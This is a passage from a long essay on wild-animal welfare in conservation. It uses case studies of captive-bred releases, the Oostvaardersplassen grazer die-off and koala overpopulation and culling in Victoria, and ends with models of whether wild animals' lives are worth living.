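A similar conflict arises within a single animal's life. A zoo that provides steady meals, warmth and safety gives its animals good welfare now but leaves them unprepared for release. Making them search for food, endure cold or react to a predator is unpleasant for them but may prevent a much worse death later. The right amount of hardship depends on whether the animal will be released, which breeding centres often don't know when it is young.

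The non-identity problem does not excuse releasing an unprepared animal. A captive-bred fox already exists before its release and could have stayed in captivity, so if it starves within three weeks, the release made it worse off. The same is true of a wild animal moved from a place where it was doing well, and Swaisgood says this kind of translocation is more common.

Some releases do help the animals involved. In "headstarting", conservationists take young reptiles or amphibians from the wild, raise them until they are too big for an introduced predator to eat, and return them. Captivity is stressful for them, but many would otherwise have died.

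### Training, pens and food

Conservationists have tried several ways to help released animals survive. One is to train captive prey animals to fear predators, for example by pairing the sight of a predator with something unpleasant. Another is a "soft release", in which they keep the animals in a pen at the site for a while and often continue feeding them after opening it. In a "hard release", they let the animals go without this support.

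The evidence for training is mixed. Keepers of golden lion tamarins, small Brazilian monkeys, taught them to search for food and climb on natural branches, but this had no effect on survival. The monkeys did best when they ranged freely around the zoo grounds before release and received extensive support afterwards. Predator training helped young prairie dogs survive after release, and those that learned alongside an experienced wild-caught adult did better still. Practice in realistic conditions may help more than isolated exercises.

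By the late 1980s the only known black-footed ferrets were 18 animals that biologists had captured in Wyoming. Researchers varied the size of the pens, let some ferrets dig burrows and hunt live prey, and tracked how each group fared after release. They used the results to design a better programme. Some of the improvement depended on ferrets killing live prey, usually prairie dogs, and the ferrets' survival rate does not count those deaths.

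Swaisgood reports that reviews comparing whole projects had not found significantly higher success with soft release. This may be because teams choose soft release for species they expect to struggle. Comparing treated and untreated animals is a better test. In 2019 Sasha Tetzlaff, Jinelle Sperry and Brett DeGregorio pooled studies of predator training, enriched enclosures and soft release. Animals prepared in these ways were about 1.5 times as likely to survive as unprepared animals, and about three times as likely to stay near the release site.

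An improvement of that size prevents more deaths than it may seem to. If a project needs 50 animals alive after a year and 30% survive, it must release about 167, and 117 die. If preparation raises survival to 45%, the project needs to release only about 111, and 61 die. Deaths fall by almost half because each animal is more likely to survive and the project needs to breed and release about 56 fewer. Better preparation therefore helps both the species and individual animals, since fewer of them live short, frightening lives.

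A high death rate after release should also be compared with the death rate among wild-born animals. In many species most wild-born young die in their first year, so a captive-bred animal with a 30% chance of surviving may be no less likely to survive than one born in the same wood. This doesn't make the outcome any better for the released animal, but it means that released animals are not necessarily worse off than the wild population they are meant to join.

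### Founders and their descendants

If a reintroduction succeeds, the released animals soon become a tiny fraction of the animals it affects. In *Ethical Considerations for Wildlife Reintroductions and Rewilding*, Thulin and Röcklinsberg (2020) give the example of beavers in Sweden, which were extinct there when people began to bring them back in 1922 and numbered more than 100,000 by 1995. They accept that some individuals will inevitably suffer and die during reintroductions, and want projects to assess the risks of different methods beforehand.

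As an invented example, suppose a project releases 100 beavers and 60 die in the first year. If the population later settles at 100,000 and 30,000 die every year, more than 80 die on an average day, which exceeds the founders' deaths in their entire first year. Deaths continue at this rate for as long as the population lasts.

The welfare effect of a successful reintroduction therefore depends almost entirely on the descendants, whose lives may be much better or much worse than the founders'. The descendants grow up where they will live, usually with a mother that knows the area. Food is often plentiful while the population is small, but as it approaches the carrying capacity, more animals go hungry or fail to find a territory, as happened to koalas in parts of Victoria after people moved them there. Monitoring the founders for two years will not detect these changes.

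A failed reintroduction can be cruel, but it adds few lives. Successful ones are the greater worry for anyone who shares Tomasik's view of nature, since they can add an enormous number of mostly bad lives. Someone who thinks that most beavers have good lives would see the same successes as a great benefit that easily outweighs the founders' suffering. Survival figures for founders do not help decide between these views. Beavers also flood land and create wetlands, which changes how many fish, frogs and insects live there, and these animals may vastly outnumber the beavers.

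Releases account for only part of wildlife recovery. Sweden had fewer than 100 roe deer in 1840 and about 300,000 in 2016. Thulin and Röcklinsberg attribute the recovery of Sweden's large plant-eaters mainly to careful hunting rules, forestry that left more for them to eat, and the near-absence of wolves and other large predators. Much of the effort came from hunters, who had founded a national association in 1830. This is strong evidence for the first two links, since people who valued deer as game helped to multiply them several thousandfold. The recovery provides little evidence about the third link, because a roe deer in a well-managed forest may eat well until a hunter kills it, and hunting can also keep the herd small enough that winter hunger is uncommon.

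## Oostvaardersplassen: grazing animals left to natural limits

At Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve between the Dutch cities of Almere and Lelystad, managers let the food supply, rather than hunting, limit the number of large grazing animals. In the winter of 2017–2018, more than 3,000 of the reserve's cattle, horses and deer died. Rangers shot most of them because they judged that the animals would not survive.

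### From 94 animals to 5,230

Dutch engineers drained the land in 1968, but it was too low and wet for industry or farming, and birds moved in. In Omroep Flevoland's *Oostvaardersplassen is 40 jaar 'Staatsnatuurmonument', gaf ruim baan aan de natuurontwikkeling*, an ecologist who has worked there since 1971 recalls that a nesting great egret was sensational news in the late 1970s. The core of the reserve has about 3,600 hectares of marsh and 1,880 hectares of grassland.

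Greylag geese keep the marsh open by eating reeds, but they also need short grass. Without grazing, the grassland would have turned into woodland, and mowing would have cost more than using animals. Managers therefore brought in Heck cattle (a German breed meant to resemble the extinct aurochs), koniks (small, hardy horses from Poland) and red deer. In the table, the figures for the founding animals come from *Natural processes, animal welfare, moral aspects and management of the Oostvaardersplassen* (2010), a report by the international committee ICMO2. The later figures come from *Vegetatie, vogels, grote herbivoren en recreatie in de Oostvaardersplassen* (Cornelissen, Beemster and Kuypers, 2018).

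| Species | Founders | Autumn 2017 | Deaths, December 2017 to April 2018 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heck cattle | 32 in 1983 | 230 | 75 | 33% |
| Konik horses | 20 in 1984 | 1,050 | 467 | 44% |
| Red deer | 42 in 1992 | 3,950 | 2,684 | 68% |
| Total | 94 | 5,230 | 3,226 | 62% |

The deer population grew by an average of 20% a year for 25 years, doubling about every four years. The cattle population peaked around 2000 and then declined, probably because the deer and horses outcompeted the cattle for food.

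### How the herds outgrew their food

The reserve had no large predators, and the fence stopped the grazers from leaving. ICMO2 also found no sign that disease was limiting their numbers, which left food and winter weather. It described the growth of such a herd with a standard formula, in which N is this year's number, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful:

next year's number = N × e^(r(1 − N/K))

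ICMO2 estimated the carrying capacity, K, at about 2,300 for the deer. If the intrinsic growth rate, r, is 0.25, a herd of 100 grows by 27% in a year and a herd of 1,150 by 13%. A herd of 2,300 stays the same size, and a herd of 3,950 shrinks by 16%. Under the formula, a herd levels off gradually, and even one far above its limit declines slowly.

The real deer herd lost 68% of its animals in five months. Even if many calves had been born the next summer, it would have been less than half its former size. The formula fails because it treats carrying capacity as fixed, whereas ICMO2 stressed that the reserve could feed far more animals in summer than in winter, and that the number it could feed varied from year to year. After mild winters in 2015–2016 and 2016–2017, when few animals died, the three herds' combined population grew by almost 700, or 15%, in the year to November 2017.

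Cornelissen and colleagues report that the following winter was slightly warmer than normal on average, but February was cold, at 0.7°C instead of the usual 2.6°C. By then the animals had used up much of their fat. They had grazed parts of the grassland down to black turf and were stripping bark from the trees. The herd had grown too large, and one cold month at that point was enough to kill most of it. Poor condition accounted for 96% of the deaths.

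### Which animals to shoot

Rangers shot 89% of the animals that died that winter, following a rule that two international committees had shaped. The government appointed the first, ICMO, after many animals died in the winter of 2004–2005. Its report *Reconciling Nature and Human Interests* (2006) considered leaving the animals alone, contraception, and two kinds of culling. In proactive culling, managers kill enough animals each year, including healthy ones, to keep the herd within its winter food supply. In reactive culling, they kill only animals in poor condition.

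ICMO thought either kind of culling could work. It recommended reactive culling because this let natural processes determine how many animals died and because the Dutch public disliked the routine killing of healthy animals. Rangers were to check the herds daily in late winter and shoot 90% of the animals that needed culling while those animals could still stand.

The next crisis came in the long winter of 2010. Television showed starving animals, parliament had them fed, and the government appointed a second committee, ICMO2. It found that rangers had reached only 75–80% of the failing animals in critical periods. It also criticized the rule that rangers wait until an animal was close to death before shooting it. Under the replacement, early reactive culling, rangers considered the weather, food and shelter as well as the animal's condition. They should shoot a very thin deer if weeks of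 cold lay ahead, but could spare it if grass was about to grow. They would leave a deer in good condition alone in either case.

ICMO2 expected that shooting animals earlier would reduce the herds slowly. It also asked managers to provide more shelter, open a corridor to the Horsterwold forest, and prepare a larger cull in case mass starvation threatened. The government told the Dutch parliament in a letter that it wanted to prevent both mass starvation and mass shooting. But in 2011 it cancelled the corridor, and the shelter was still unfinished in 2018.

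A third committee, the Externe begeleidingscommissie beheer Oostvaardersplassen, chaired by Pieter van Geel, reviewed the results in *Advies Beheer Oostvaardersplassen* (2018). It concluded that early reactive culling was adequate in mild winters but let the herds build up to peaks. In 2017–2018, rangers shot close to the 90% of dying animals that ICMO had asked for, so a failure to shoot enough of them does not explain the disaster. Shooting spares an animal the last stage of starvation, but it cannot prevent hunger if rangers shoot only animals that have already become thin.

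### What a fence changes

Staatsbosbeheer, the state forestry service that runs the reserve, defended the system, as did Frans Vera, the ecologist there whose ideas had shaped it. They argued that the animals spent most of their lives free, in natural social groups, and that hunger limits wild herds too. ICMO2 supported much of this, finding that the animals could show almost their full range of natural behaviour and that their welfare was broadly similar to that of comparable wild herds, apart from the lack of shelter. Dying animals suffered for less time than in herds where no one shoots starving animals, but for longer than in herds where predators control numbers.

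Large die-offs also happen elsewhere. ICMO pointed to the red deer on Rum and the Soay sheep on St Kilda, both in Scotland. In over 40% of years, more than 30% of the animals die. More than half die in about one year in six on Rum and one in five on St Kilda. But these are islands, so the animals cannot leave either. These cases show that herds can starve without a fence, but not that herds able to walk to better ground would starve as often.

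The claim that most of each animal's life was good is weakest for the young. ICMO2 reported that in the five years before 2010, 20–60% of foals and 10–40% of deer calves died each year, ultimately for lack of food. A foal that dies in its first March has spent much of its life in a hungry winter. Adults did not necessarily live long either. According to the van Geel committee, 20–30% of the horses and deer died in an average year. In a stable herd that loses 25% a year, the average lifespan is four years, while a well-kept horse can live past 20.

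Opponents of the policy saw captive animals going hungry within sight of people who could help them. In January 2018, before the cold arrived, the Dutch veterinary association called for a large reduction in the herds. Protesters began feeding animals at the fence in February. The provincial government then ordered official feeding to calm the unrest, and Staatsbosbeheer put out 600 tonnes of hay between March and early May.

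Much of the dispute was about whether the fence gave people a duty of care that they don't have towards other wild animals. ICMO2 argued that the fence had "no direct consequences for ethical considerations", because herds in a larger area would only grow until they ran short of food again. That prediction about numbers is plausible, but an animal that can leave in a bad month may survive it, which is partly why ICMO2 wanted the corridor. ICMO2 also wrote in the same report that managers should deal with starvation caused by the animals' inability to migrate.

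The better argument for a duty of care is that people controlled the conditions. They chose the species, put up the fence and decided how many animals to remove. A dog owner who locks away the food cannot excuse a starving dog by pointing out that stray dogs starve too. The horses and cattle also came from domesticated stock, although by 2010 ICMO2 placed all three species somewhere between wild and domestic.

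In 1996 the government classified the grazers as wild, and the courts accepted this. But the van Geel committee, following later court rulings, treated them as wild animals that people keep. It noted that Dutch law already required people to prevent or limit harm even to wild animals. The committee accepted that animals lose weight in winter and that some suffering is part of life, but held that nobody should allow unnecessary suffering in what it called an incomplete natural system.

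A duty of care does not by itself settle whether managers should feed the animals or keep fewer of them. Both international committees opposed winter feeding because more animals would survive to breed, leaving more to feed the next winter. Hay also comes too late for an animal that has begun to break down its own muscle, and rich food can kill a deer whose gut has adapted to coarse winter plants. Contraception would require managers to catch or dart a large share of the females every year, which ICMO2 estimated would cost over €1,000 per animal.

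Non-identity reasoning supports the vets' position here. A deer that starved in 2018 had a complaint, because it would have been better off sharing the grass with fewer others, whereas a calf that was never conceived would have had none. But contraception was impractical, so keeping the herd small meant shooting healthy deer, and those deer would also have a complaint unless they would otherwise have starved.

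### Fewer animals

The van Geel committee recommended a limit on numbers. It wanted to turn 500 hectares of the grassland into wetter ground for birds and use another 300 for trees and bushes where the grazers could shelter, which would leave about 1,080 hectares of grassland. In the mid-1990s, before the worst problems, the reserve had held about 1.4 grazers per hectare, compared with 2.8 at the start of the winter of 2017–2018. At the mid-1990s density, 1,080 hectares can support about 1,500 animals.

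The committee also advised cutting the herds to 1,100 in 2018 so that the vegetation could recover. At the end of March about 2,260 animals were still alive. The committee proposed moving about 180 horses to other reserves, shooting about 980 deer, and leaving the cattle alone. About 260 more animals died in April, so fewer had to be removed than these figures suggest. In future, about 90% of the grazers were to be in fairly good or good condition and able to get through the winter without extra food.

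Killing on this scale is not unusual. The van Geel committee mentions that hunters on the Veluwe, a large area of forest and heath, shot 1,212 red deer in 2016–2017, or 47% of the population. A high death rate is a poor measure of how badly a herd lives, because deer that hunters shoot in autumn may have been well fed until that day, while most of those that died at Oostvaardersplassen in 2018 had first gone hungry.

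The new policy was still in place in 2025. Staatsbosbeheer has instructions to reduce the herds so that all the grazers have enough food throughout the year, according to its *Werkbezoek dieren Oostvaardersplassen* (2025). It gives extra food only in exceptional cases, and the agreed trigger is an average body condition score of 2 among the cattle. Its *Werkbezoek dierenarts* (2025), on a vet's visit that December, adds that rangers check the herds several times a week, watch any animal that stays apart from the others, and call a vet if necessary.

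During these checks, the vet cannot score animals that are too far away, hidden behind others or lying in the reeds. If sick animals are more likely to lie down out of sight, the average score will make the herd look healthier than it is. Outside oversight is also limited. When a political party asked about reports that grazers had died from eating ragwort, a poisonous plant, the province of Flevoland replied in *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen FvD Mededeling review Oostvaardersplassen* that monitoring the animals' health was Staatsbosbeheer's responsibility, and declined to request the post-mortem reports.

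Birds are again the main purpose of the reserve. Staatsbosbeheer's *Jaarrapportage Oostvaardersplassen 2025* describes huge numbers of wading birds on mud that the dry summer exposed, and the last months of a project to restore the western marsh. The province announced its current plan for the reserve, which runs until 2029, in *Besluit beleid Natura 2000-beheerplan Oostvaardersplassen 2024-2029 in gemeente Lelystad* (2024).

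### Birds, nature or grazers?

The first of the four links requires that people valued the kind of animal that multiplied. In 1983 they valued birds and used the grazers to keep the grass short. By 2015, however, the official plan said that the grazers had a value of their own, and several people told the van Geel committee that the grazers had gone from a means to an end. Visitors also admired the herds.

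Yet the managers did not aim to preserve any of the three species or make it plentiful. ICMO said that if the cattle lost the competition for food and disappeared, people should accept this as natural. ICMO2 wrote that maximising the number of grazers was not an aim, and it found no evidence that most of the protected bird species needed such heavy grazing. A commitment to naturalness explains the policy better than fondness for horses or deer does. The case therefore supports Tomasik's fear about people who love wild nature much more than it supports a warning about compassion for a new kind of being.

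The second link is strong for the grazers, because people brought in 94 animals and let them multiply to 5,230. It is less clear whether the reserve added animals overall. The van Geel committee reports that as the grazers ate the tall grass and bushes, hares, rabbits, voles and frogs became much scarcer or disappeared, while geese, lapwings and golden plovers came in large numbers. A few thousand deer may have displaced far more voles. If the land had become farmland, as some planners wanted, it might have held dairy cows instead.

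Many of the added lives were poor in that the animals went hungry, often while young. Nobody has shown that a typical life in the reserve was not worth living. That judgment depends on how one weighs a hungry winter against the rest of the year.

The fourth link holds for a long time and then breaks. Thirteen years passed between the public debate of 2005 and the decision to limit the herds, and the pressure for that decision came largely from protesters, vets and provincial politicians. But concern for individual animals also helped delay it. ICMO chose reactive culling partly because the public did not want managers to shoot healthy animals. Shooting healthy deer every autumn from 2006 would probably have kept the herd well below 3,950, and far fewer would have starved.

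## Koalas in Victoria: a rescue followed by starvation

Conservationists in Victoria, in south-eastern Australia, saved the koala by moving it to new places. At several of those places, the koalas multiplied until they had killed the trees they fed on, and then starved.

### From the fur trade to 250 release sites

Hunters killed koalas for the fur trade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while settlers cleared much of the forest. Whisson and Harwood write in *Hanging in the balance* that by the 1920s people thought the species was nearly extinct in Victoria. A few populations survived on the mainland. Those on French Island and Phillip Island, near Melbourne, descended from a small number of koalas that people had put there.

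French Island had no hunters, few predators and little disease, so its koalas multiplied, and officials began using them to stock other places. Between 1923 and 2006, officials moved about 24,600 koalas to more than 250 sites in Victoria and South Australia. The state environment department (DEECA) gives a figure of over 40,000 in its *Victorian Koala Management Strategy* (2023), though the sources for both figures cite the same history, Menkhorst's *Hunted, marooned, re-introduced, contracepted* (2008).

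A 1933 newspaper article, *PRESERVING KOALA BEARS*, put the number of koalas left in Victoria at 1,000. It quoted the chief inspector of fisheries and game, who had moved about 150 koalas to Quail Island and said he had never seen healthier ones. Ten years later, visitors to the island found bare, dying trees and dead and starving koalas, as ecologists recount in The Conversation's *Victorian koalas are eating themselves out of house and home*. For decades afterwards, the usual response to crowding was to relieve the site by moving koalas to stock another.

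Victoria had about 225,000 koalas in 2024, according to the Arthur Rylah Institute's *The great Victorian koala survey*, which describes the state's first comprehensive count. Even if the 1933 figure was only a guess, the population has grown enormously.

### Seventy-five koalas at Cape Otway

In 1981, officials moved 75 koalas from French Island to Cape Otway, a headland with about 450 hectares of manna gum woodland, or six hectares per koala. *Koalas at Cape Otway* (2021), a fact sheet from the former environment department, DELWP, puts the sustainable density at about one koala per hectare. The strategy of DELWP's successor, DEECA, recommends intervening at 1.6 koalas per hectare.

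Whisson, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to Respond to Food Resource Decline Has Catastrophic Consequences for Koalas*, searched every tree at six woodland sites each September. They found an average of 10.1 koalas per hectare in 2011, 14.2 in 2012 and 18.4 in 2013. The most crowded spots had 20 or more.

If the whole woodland became as crowded as these sites, its koala population had grown by about 16% a year since 1981. At that rate, the density would have passed one koala per hectare in about 1993, twenty years before the collapse. The Victorian Government's timeline, *Koalas at Cape Otway*, dates the first over-browsing to the mid-2000s and the first local complaints to the late 2000s. The emergency programme began in 2013.

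By September 2013, koalas had stripped 71% of the trees bare or almost bare. Whisson and colleagues were tracking 21 koalas with radio collars, and all but one were still in good condition. By the end of November, 15 of the 21 had starved to death or become so thin that vets put them down. Eight of the females had abandoned their young.

The government sent in vets three times in 2013 and 2014 to kill koalas that were too weak to recover. It did not publicise this, and in March 2015 newspapers reported the "secret culling" of about 700 koalas. DEECA now puts the number at about 1,400. The ecologists in The Conversation denied that it was a cull, because the aim was to end suffering, not to reduce the population. Most of the koalas that died were probably not euthanised. Euthanasia accounted for only a third of the 15 deaths among the collared koalas. If that was typical, about 4,200 koalas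 died at Cape Otway, but the small sample makes this a very rough estimate.

### Why they ran out of food

Manna gum leaves are soft, moist and rich in protein that koalas digest easily. When koalas strip a tree, it sprouts new leaves that are just as nutritious, until the tree exhausts its reserves and dies. The koalas can therefore stay healthy and keep breeding while they destroy their food supply, so checking their condition gives managers little warning.

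Few adults die young at such sites, and a healthy female can produce one offspring a year for eight to ten years. In many other populations, infection with the bacterium *Chlamydia* makes females infertile. DEECA gives fertility rates of 66–81% in unaffected populations and 0–56% in affected ones. French Island's koalas are largely free of the disease, which made them good founders and helps explain why their descendants multiplied so fast.

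Isolation matters on French Island, where koalas have nowhere to go, but it explains much less at Cape Otway. The herds at Oostvaardersplassen starved behind a fence, whereas the Cape Otway koalas had a large mixed forest less than three kilometres away and mostly stayed where they were. When the food ran out, the centre of a collared koala's range shifted by an average of only 144 metres. Whisson and colleagues suggest that koalas keep to a small area that has met their needs in the past. Gut microbes may also limit them to one kind of tree. *Faecal inoculations alter the gastrointestinal microbiome and allow dietary expansion* describes an experiment in which koalas from Cape Otway ate a wider diet after researchers changed their microbes. But earlier generations of koalas often coped with unfamiliar trees after a move, so microbes cannot be the whole explanation.

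### Implants, moves and euthanasia

From 2015, the government tried to reduce the population at Cape Otway before it collapsed again. Vets gave females contraceptive hormone implants, moved healthy koalas to the Great Otway National Park, and killed those in very poor health. The table combines figures from the department's fact sheet and timeline.

| Programme | Koalas assessed | Females given implants | Koalas moved | Koalas euthanised |
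|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 395 | 166 | 36 | 54 |
| November–December 2015 | 528 | 213 | 448 | 70 |
| May 2016 | 259 | 184 | 0 | 10 |
| November–December 2016 | 343 | 95 | 290 | 28 |
| May 2017 | 280 | 94 | 195 | 18 |
| May 2018 | 217 | 67 | 130 | 13 |
| Total | 2,022 | 819 | 1,099 | 193 |

(For 2018, the timeline says that 133 females received implants, but according to the fact sheet that was the number of females caught.)

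Average density fell from 13.9 koalas per hectare in October 2015 to 1.8 in March 2018. By November 2020 it had risen to 2.75, with about 330 koalas in the remaining 120 hectares of woodland. Moving koalas probably caused most of the decline. If the woodland covered 120 hectares throughout, it held about 1,670 koalas in October 2015, and the programmes moved or killed almost 1,300. The implants helped by limiting births that would have replaced the koalas removed.

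Translocation gives quick relief, but it can harm the koalas, and suitable release sites are running out. The department's monitoring suggested that the koalas it moved from Cape Otway fared better than those left in the damaged woodland. Elsewhere the results have been worse. The ecologists writing in The Conversation cite one study in which a move raised a koala's risk of dying within a year by 40%, and unpublished work suggesting that up to 90% may die if the new habitat has different food trees. Arthur Rylah Institute's *Literature review* found lower survival among koalas released on farmland or in forest patches smaller than 100 hectares.

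Contraception avoids these risks. In a trial that Menkhorst describes, implants prevented all births for up to six years. In another, on French Island, vasectomies cut the share of females with pouch young from 87% to 36% over two breeding seasons. Ramsey, Watters and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term fertility control reduces overabundant koala populations and mitigates their impacts*, found that two long-term programmes reduced koala numbers and damage to trees.

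Contraception can prevent a crisis if managers start early, but it works too slowly to end one, because it prevents births without reducing the number of koalas already feeding. About 12% of the collared koalas at Cape Otway died each year before the collapse. At that death rate, even if no female had bred again after 2013, the density would have taken about 19 years to fall from 18.4 to 1.6 per hectare. A fall from two per hectare to 1.6 would have taken less than two years.

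Sterilisation is also expensive, because somebody has to catch each koala in a tree. *Balancing High Densities and Conservation Targets to Optimise Koala Management Strategies* (Saltré, Peters and colleagues, 2026) models a growing population in the hills near Adelaide, in South Australia. The Australian Museum, where Saltré works, reports that sterilising about 22% of adult females a year would stabilise the population and cost A$34 million over 25 years.

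### Shooting from helicopters at Budj Bim

Budj Bim National Park, in south-west Victoria, has had a fertility control programme for many years. In March 2025 a bushfire burned through the park. The Victorian Government says its teams assessed 2,219 koalas and euthanised 48% of them, or about 1,065. Marksmen shot many of these from a helicopter. Early news reports had put the number at about 700.

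The government said it shot the koalas because they had severe burns or no food left, and because most were in places too dangerous for crews to reach on foot. James Todd, the department's chief biodiversity officer, said the only alternative was to let them "deteriorate and die slowly and painfully". Critics doubted that anyone could judge a koala's injuries from the air or be sure of a clean kill. One member told the Parliament of Victoria (2026) that crews had recovered fewer than eight of the bodies, so nobody knew whether the shooting had worked as intended. Whisson and Harwood, who accept that euthanasia is sometimes necessary, criticise the government for issuing no public statement until 9 May, two weeks after the flights ended.

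Budj Bim is weaker evidence than Cape Otway that the rescue led to suffering. According to *Tourists confronted as popular island’s famous koalas die*, the park had 1 to 1.5 koalas per hectare before the fire. That density was already causing concern about food but was below DEECA's threshold for stepping in. A fire would have burned koalas at any density, though fewer koalas would have meant fewer casualties and more unburnt leaves for each survivor.

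### Starvation on French Island

In October 2025 the crisis returned to French Island, which had supplied most of the koalas. Renee Heath, a member of the state parliament, said the island had 12,000 koalas, more than twice the sustainable number (Parliament of Victoria, *Constituency questions*, 2025). Another member, Georgie Purcell, passed on reports from former government staff of koalas starving in the trees with dead joeys in their pouches (Parliament of Victoria, *Koala management*, 2025).

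Vets began assessing koalas in the worst-affected areas that December. They euthanised 105, gave contraceptive implants to 62 females and released 112 healthy males, according to the Phillip Island & San Remo Advertiser's *French Island koalas assessed*. If Heath's figure is right and half the koalas are female, about 1% of the females received implants. That will have almost no effect on the island's population unless many more females are treated.

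Parks Victoria ruled out moving large numbers of koalas because of "severe risks" to their health (*Health assessments underway for French Island koalas*, 2025). Scott Coutts, a retired ranger, called the programme a "band-aid treatment" in the Sentinel-Times article *Doomed French Island koalas a symptom of management failure statewide*. He said the government should have given implants to as many females as possible more than ten years earlier, and planted corridors of trees before that. Patricia Hunt, a local conservationist, said sterilisation had once been under way on the island and that she did not know why it had stopped.

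Paloczi, in *French Island koala crisis*, blames the crisis on both the island's worst drought in 80 years and too little population control. Some people have also complained of secrecy, and Independent Australia reported in June 2026 that the government had not answered a freedom of information request about koala numbers on the island. That September, the government announced more than A$1 million for French Island, including funding for work on a long-term plan (Premier of Victoria, *$2.6 Million Boost For Victoria's Koalas*, 2026).

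### Other causes

Koala populations that people did not introduce also boom and crash. Whisson and colleagues cite outbreaks of starvation since 1908, some of them in such populations, though most have been on islands or at release sites. *Ecological history of the koala and implications for management* attributes the booms and crashes to changes in how people manage land.

Josey Sharrad of the International Fund for Animal Welfare argues that habitat loss is the root cause of both the starvation in Victoria and the decline of koalas further north (Sharrad, in *Victoria’s shameful secret*). Clearing has left many koalas in small patches of forest. But there was no significant clearing at Cape Otway after 1981, and the koalas destroyed the woodland there. More trees would have delayed the collapse but not prevented it, because a population that doubles every five years would need only five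 more years to fill twice the woodland.

Blue gum plantations are a bigger complication. Since the early 1990s, timber companies have planted about 80,000 hectares of blue gum, mostly in the south-west and largely on cleared farmland. Koalas eat blue gum, and the Arthur Rylah Institute found more than six times as many per hectare in these plantations as in the native forest nearby. About 51,700 koalas, nearly a quarter of the state's total, live in hardwood plantations. When a company harvests one, it must leave standing any tree with a koala in it and the eight trees around it, but the koala soon has to find somewhere else to live. Some move into Budj Bim, where they are undoing the effects of the fertility programme. These koalas multiplied because of the demand for timber, even if most descend from animals that conservationists released.

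### Endangered in the north

In 2022 the Australian government listed koalas as endangered in Queensland, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory. A person who cares about the species should therefore want more koalas in Brisbane and fewer on French Island. DEECA worries that sending surplus koalas north could spread disease and unsuitable genes. Victorian koalas also have longer fur, which would be a burden in a hotter climate.

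The contrast makes the Victorian problem harder to explain to the public. DEECA complains of inaccurate media reports that the koala is "functionally extinct", which make contraception or euthanasia look perverse. There is a reasonable case for keeping many koalas in Victoria as insurance, since a warming climate may make the state more important to the species. But insurance doesn't require 18 koalas per hectare, and a population's size is a poor guide to its security when most of the animals descend from a few founders. In Deakin University's *Expert calls for new approach to save Victoria's koalas*, Desley Whisson says that crowded populations also affect policy, with few resources going to declining populations or to the genetically diverse koalas of South Gippsland.

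### The four links

The first link, valuing a kind of animal, is clear. Officials moved koalas to save the species, and SBS's *Starving koalas headed for cull in Vic* says those in the Cape Otway region were also meant to attract tourists.

The second link is strong at the release sites. Cape Otway's thousands of koalas descended from 75 that people released there. Across the state, it is less clear how many koalas the rescue added, because the surviving mainland populations might have spread on their own once hunting stopped, and the plantations would have fed their descendants too. A full count would also include harm to other animals. DEECA cites research showing that Cape Otway had fewer kinds of birds after koalas stripped the trees.

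Whether many of the added lives were poor depends on the place. Koalas live at fairly low densities across most of Victoria, and nobody has shown that starvation is common there. Even at Cape Otway, most of the collared adults were in good condition until a few weeks before they died, so they may have had several good years before a terrible end, though their last young had no good years before it.

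There are also signs of longer-lasting harm. For the state survey, a vet examined 68 koalas from seven places and euthanised 29 of them (43%) because of chronic poor health. Researchers chose some of the places because of known concerns about disease or genetics, so 43% is not an estimate for the whole state. Dental disease affected 37% of the koalas, and just over half of those cases involved misaligned teeth, a partly inherited defect that makes chewing difficult. The rescue restocked the state from a few island founders, which may have made such defects more common through inbreeding and so harmed koalas that have never gone hungry.

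The fourth link holds in part. Concerned people did correct the crowding at Cape Otway, but only after a mass starvation, and DEECA admits that managers have generally acted only once the damage was visible. They act late partly because people are fond of koalas. Victoria culls kangaroos, but Whisson says national policy prohibits culling koalas, and DEECA calls the lack of public support for culling them understandable. To hold Cape Otway at one koala per hectare from 1993, managers would have had to prevent the birth of, or remove, about 72 koalas a year. Over twenty years that is about 1,440 koalas, roughly as many as vets killed in 2013 and 2014, and far fewer koalas would have starved.

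Contraceptive implants were available from the late 1990s, and few koala advocates objected to them as strongly as to shooting, so the ban on culling does not excuse the delay. Money and foresight were also lacking. On French Island, some of the strongest calls for contraception have come from people who love koalas. Hunt regrets that the sterilisation stopped, yet also wants the government to breed koalas with better genes on Phillip Island and release them wherever there is plenty of habitat.

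## Models of whether wild lives are worth living

The Dutch herds and the Victorian koalas were large mammals with few young, and people could see them starving. Most of the animals that rewilding and habitat protection affect are much smaller. A restored wetland may be known for its cranes, but it holds far more frogs, fish and insects, and vets don't score their condition. Whether many of the added lives are poor, as the third link requires, therefore depends mainly on how these small animals fare. Nobody has recorded this directly, so researchers have built models that combine what ecologists know about births and deaths with assumptions about what animals feel.

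### Two survivors from each pair

If a population stays the same size, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to breed. The rest die before breeding, however many are born.

| | Pair with 4 young in a lifetime | Pair with 1,000 young in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Young that survive to breed | 2 | 2 |
| Young that die first | 2 | 998 |
| Share that die first | 50% | 99.8% |
| Early deaths for each survivor | 1 | 499 |

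Many species are closer to the second column or far beyond it. Tomasik cites estimates that a lioness has 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young, a trout 20,000 and a cod a million or more.

In a 1995 paper proposing a new science of "welfare biology", the economist Yew-Kwang Ng drew attention to these early deaths. Ng presumed that animals that die before mating usually have bad lives, writing that "it is difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life". In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), the philosopher Oscar Horta argues that people misjudge nature because they picture an adult elephant or gazelle. A more typical wild animal is a hatchling that starves or is eaten soon after it becomes conscious. Horta concludes that nature contains far more suffering than happiness. Tomasik agrees, and adds that even the adults of small species often live only weeks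 or months, which leaves little time for pleasure to make up for a painful death.

The arithmetic is sound for any stable population, but species vary in when their young die. The charity Animal Ethics compared models of 257 wild populations from 126 species and found that even some insects have fairly high juvenile survival. To infer a miserable life from an early death, Horta and Tomasik need further assumptions about when young animals start to feel, how bad dying is, and how good their lives are before they die.

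### What else the argument needs

Some invented figures show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a surviving adult's life, including its death, is worth 700 good days, and each early death cancels out five good days. The table gives the total for the two survivors and all the young that die.

| Assumption about the young that die | Pair with 4 young | Pair with 1,000 young |
|---|---|---|
| All can suffer, and none has a good day first | 1,390 | −3,590 |
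| Only 10% can suffer by the time they die | 1,399 | 901 |
| All can suffer, but each has four good days first | 1,398 | 402 |

The pair with 4 young does well in every row, while the total for the pair with 1,000 changes sign.

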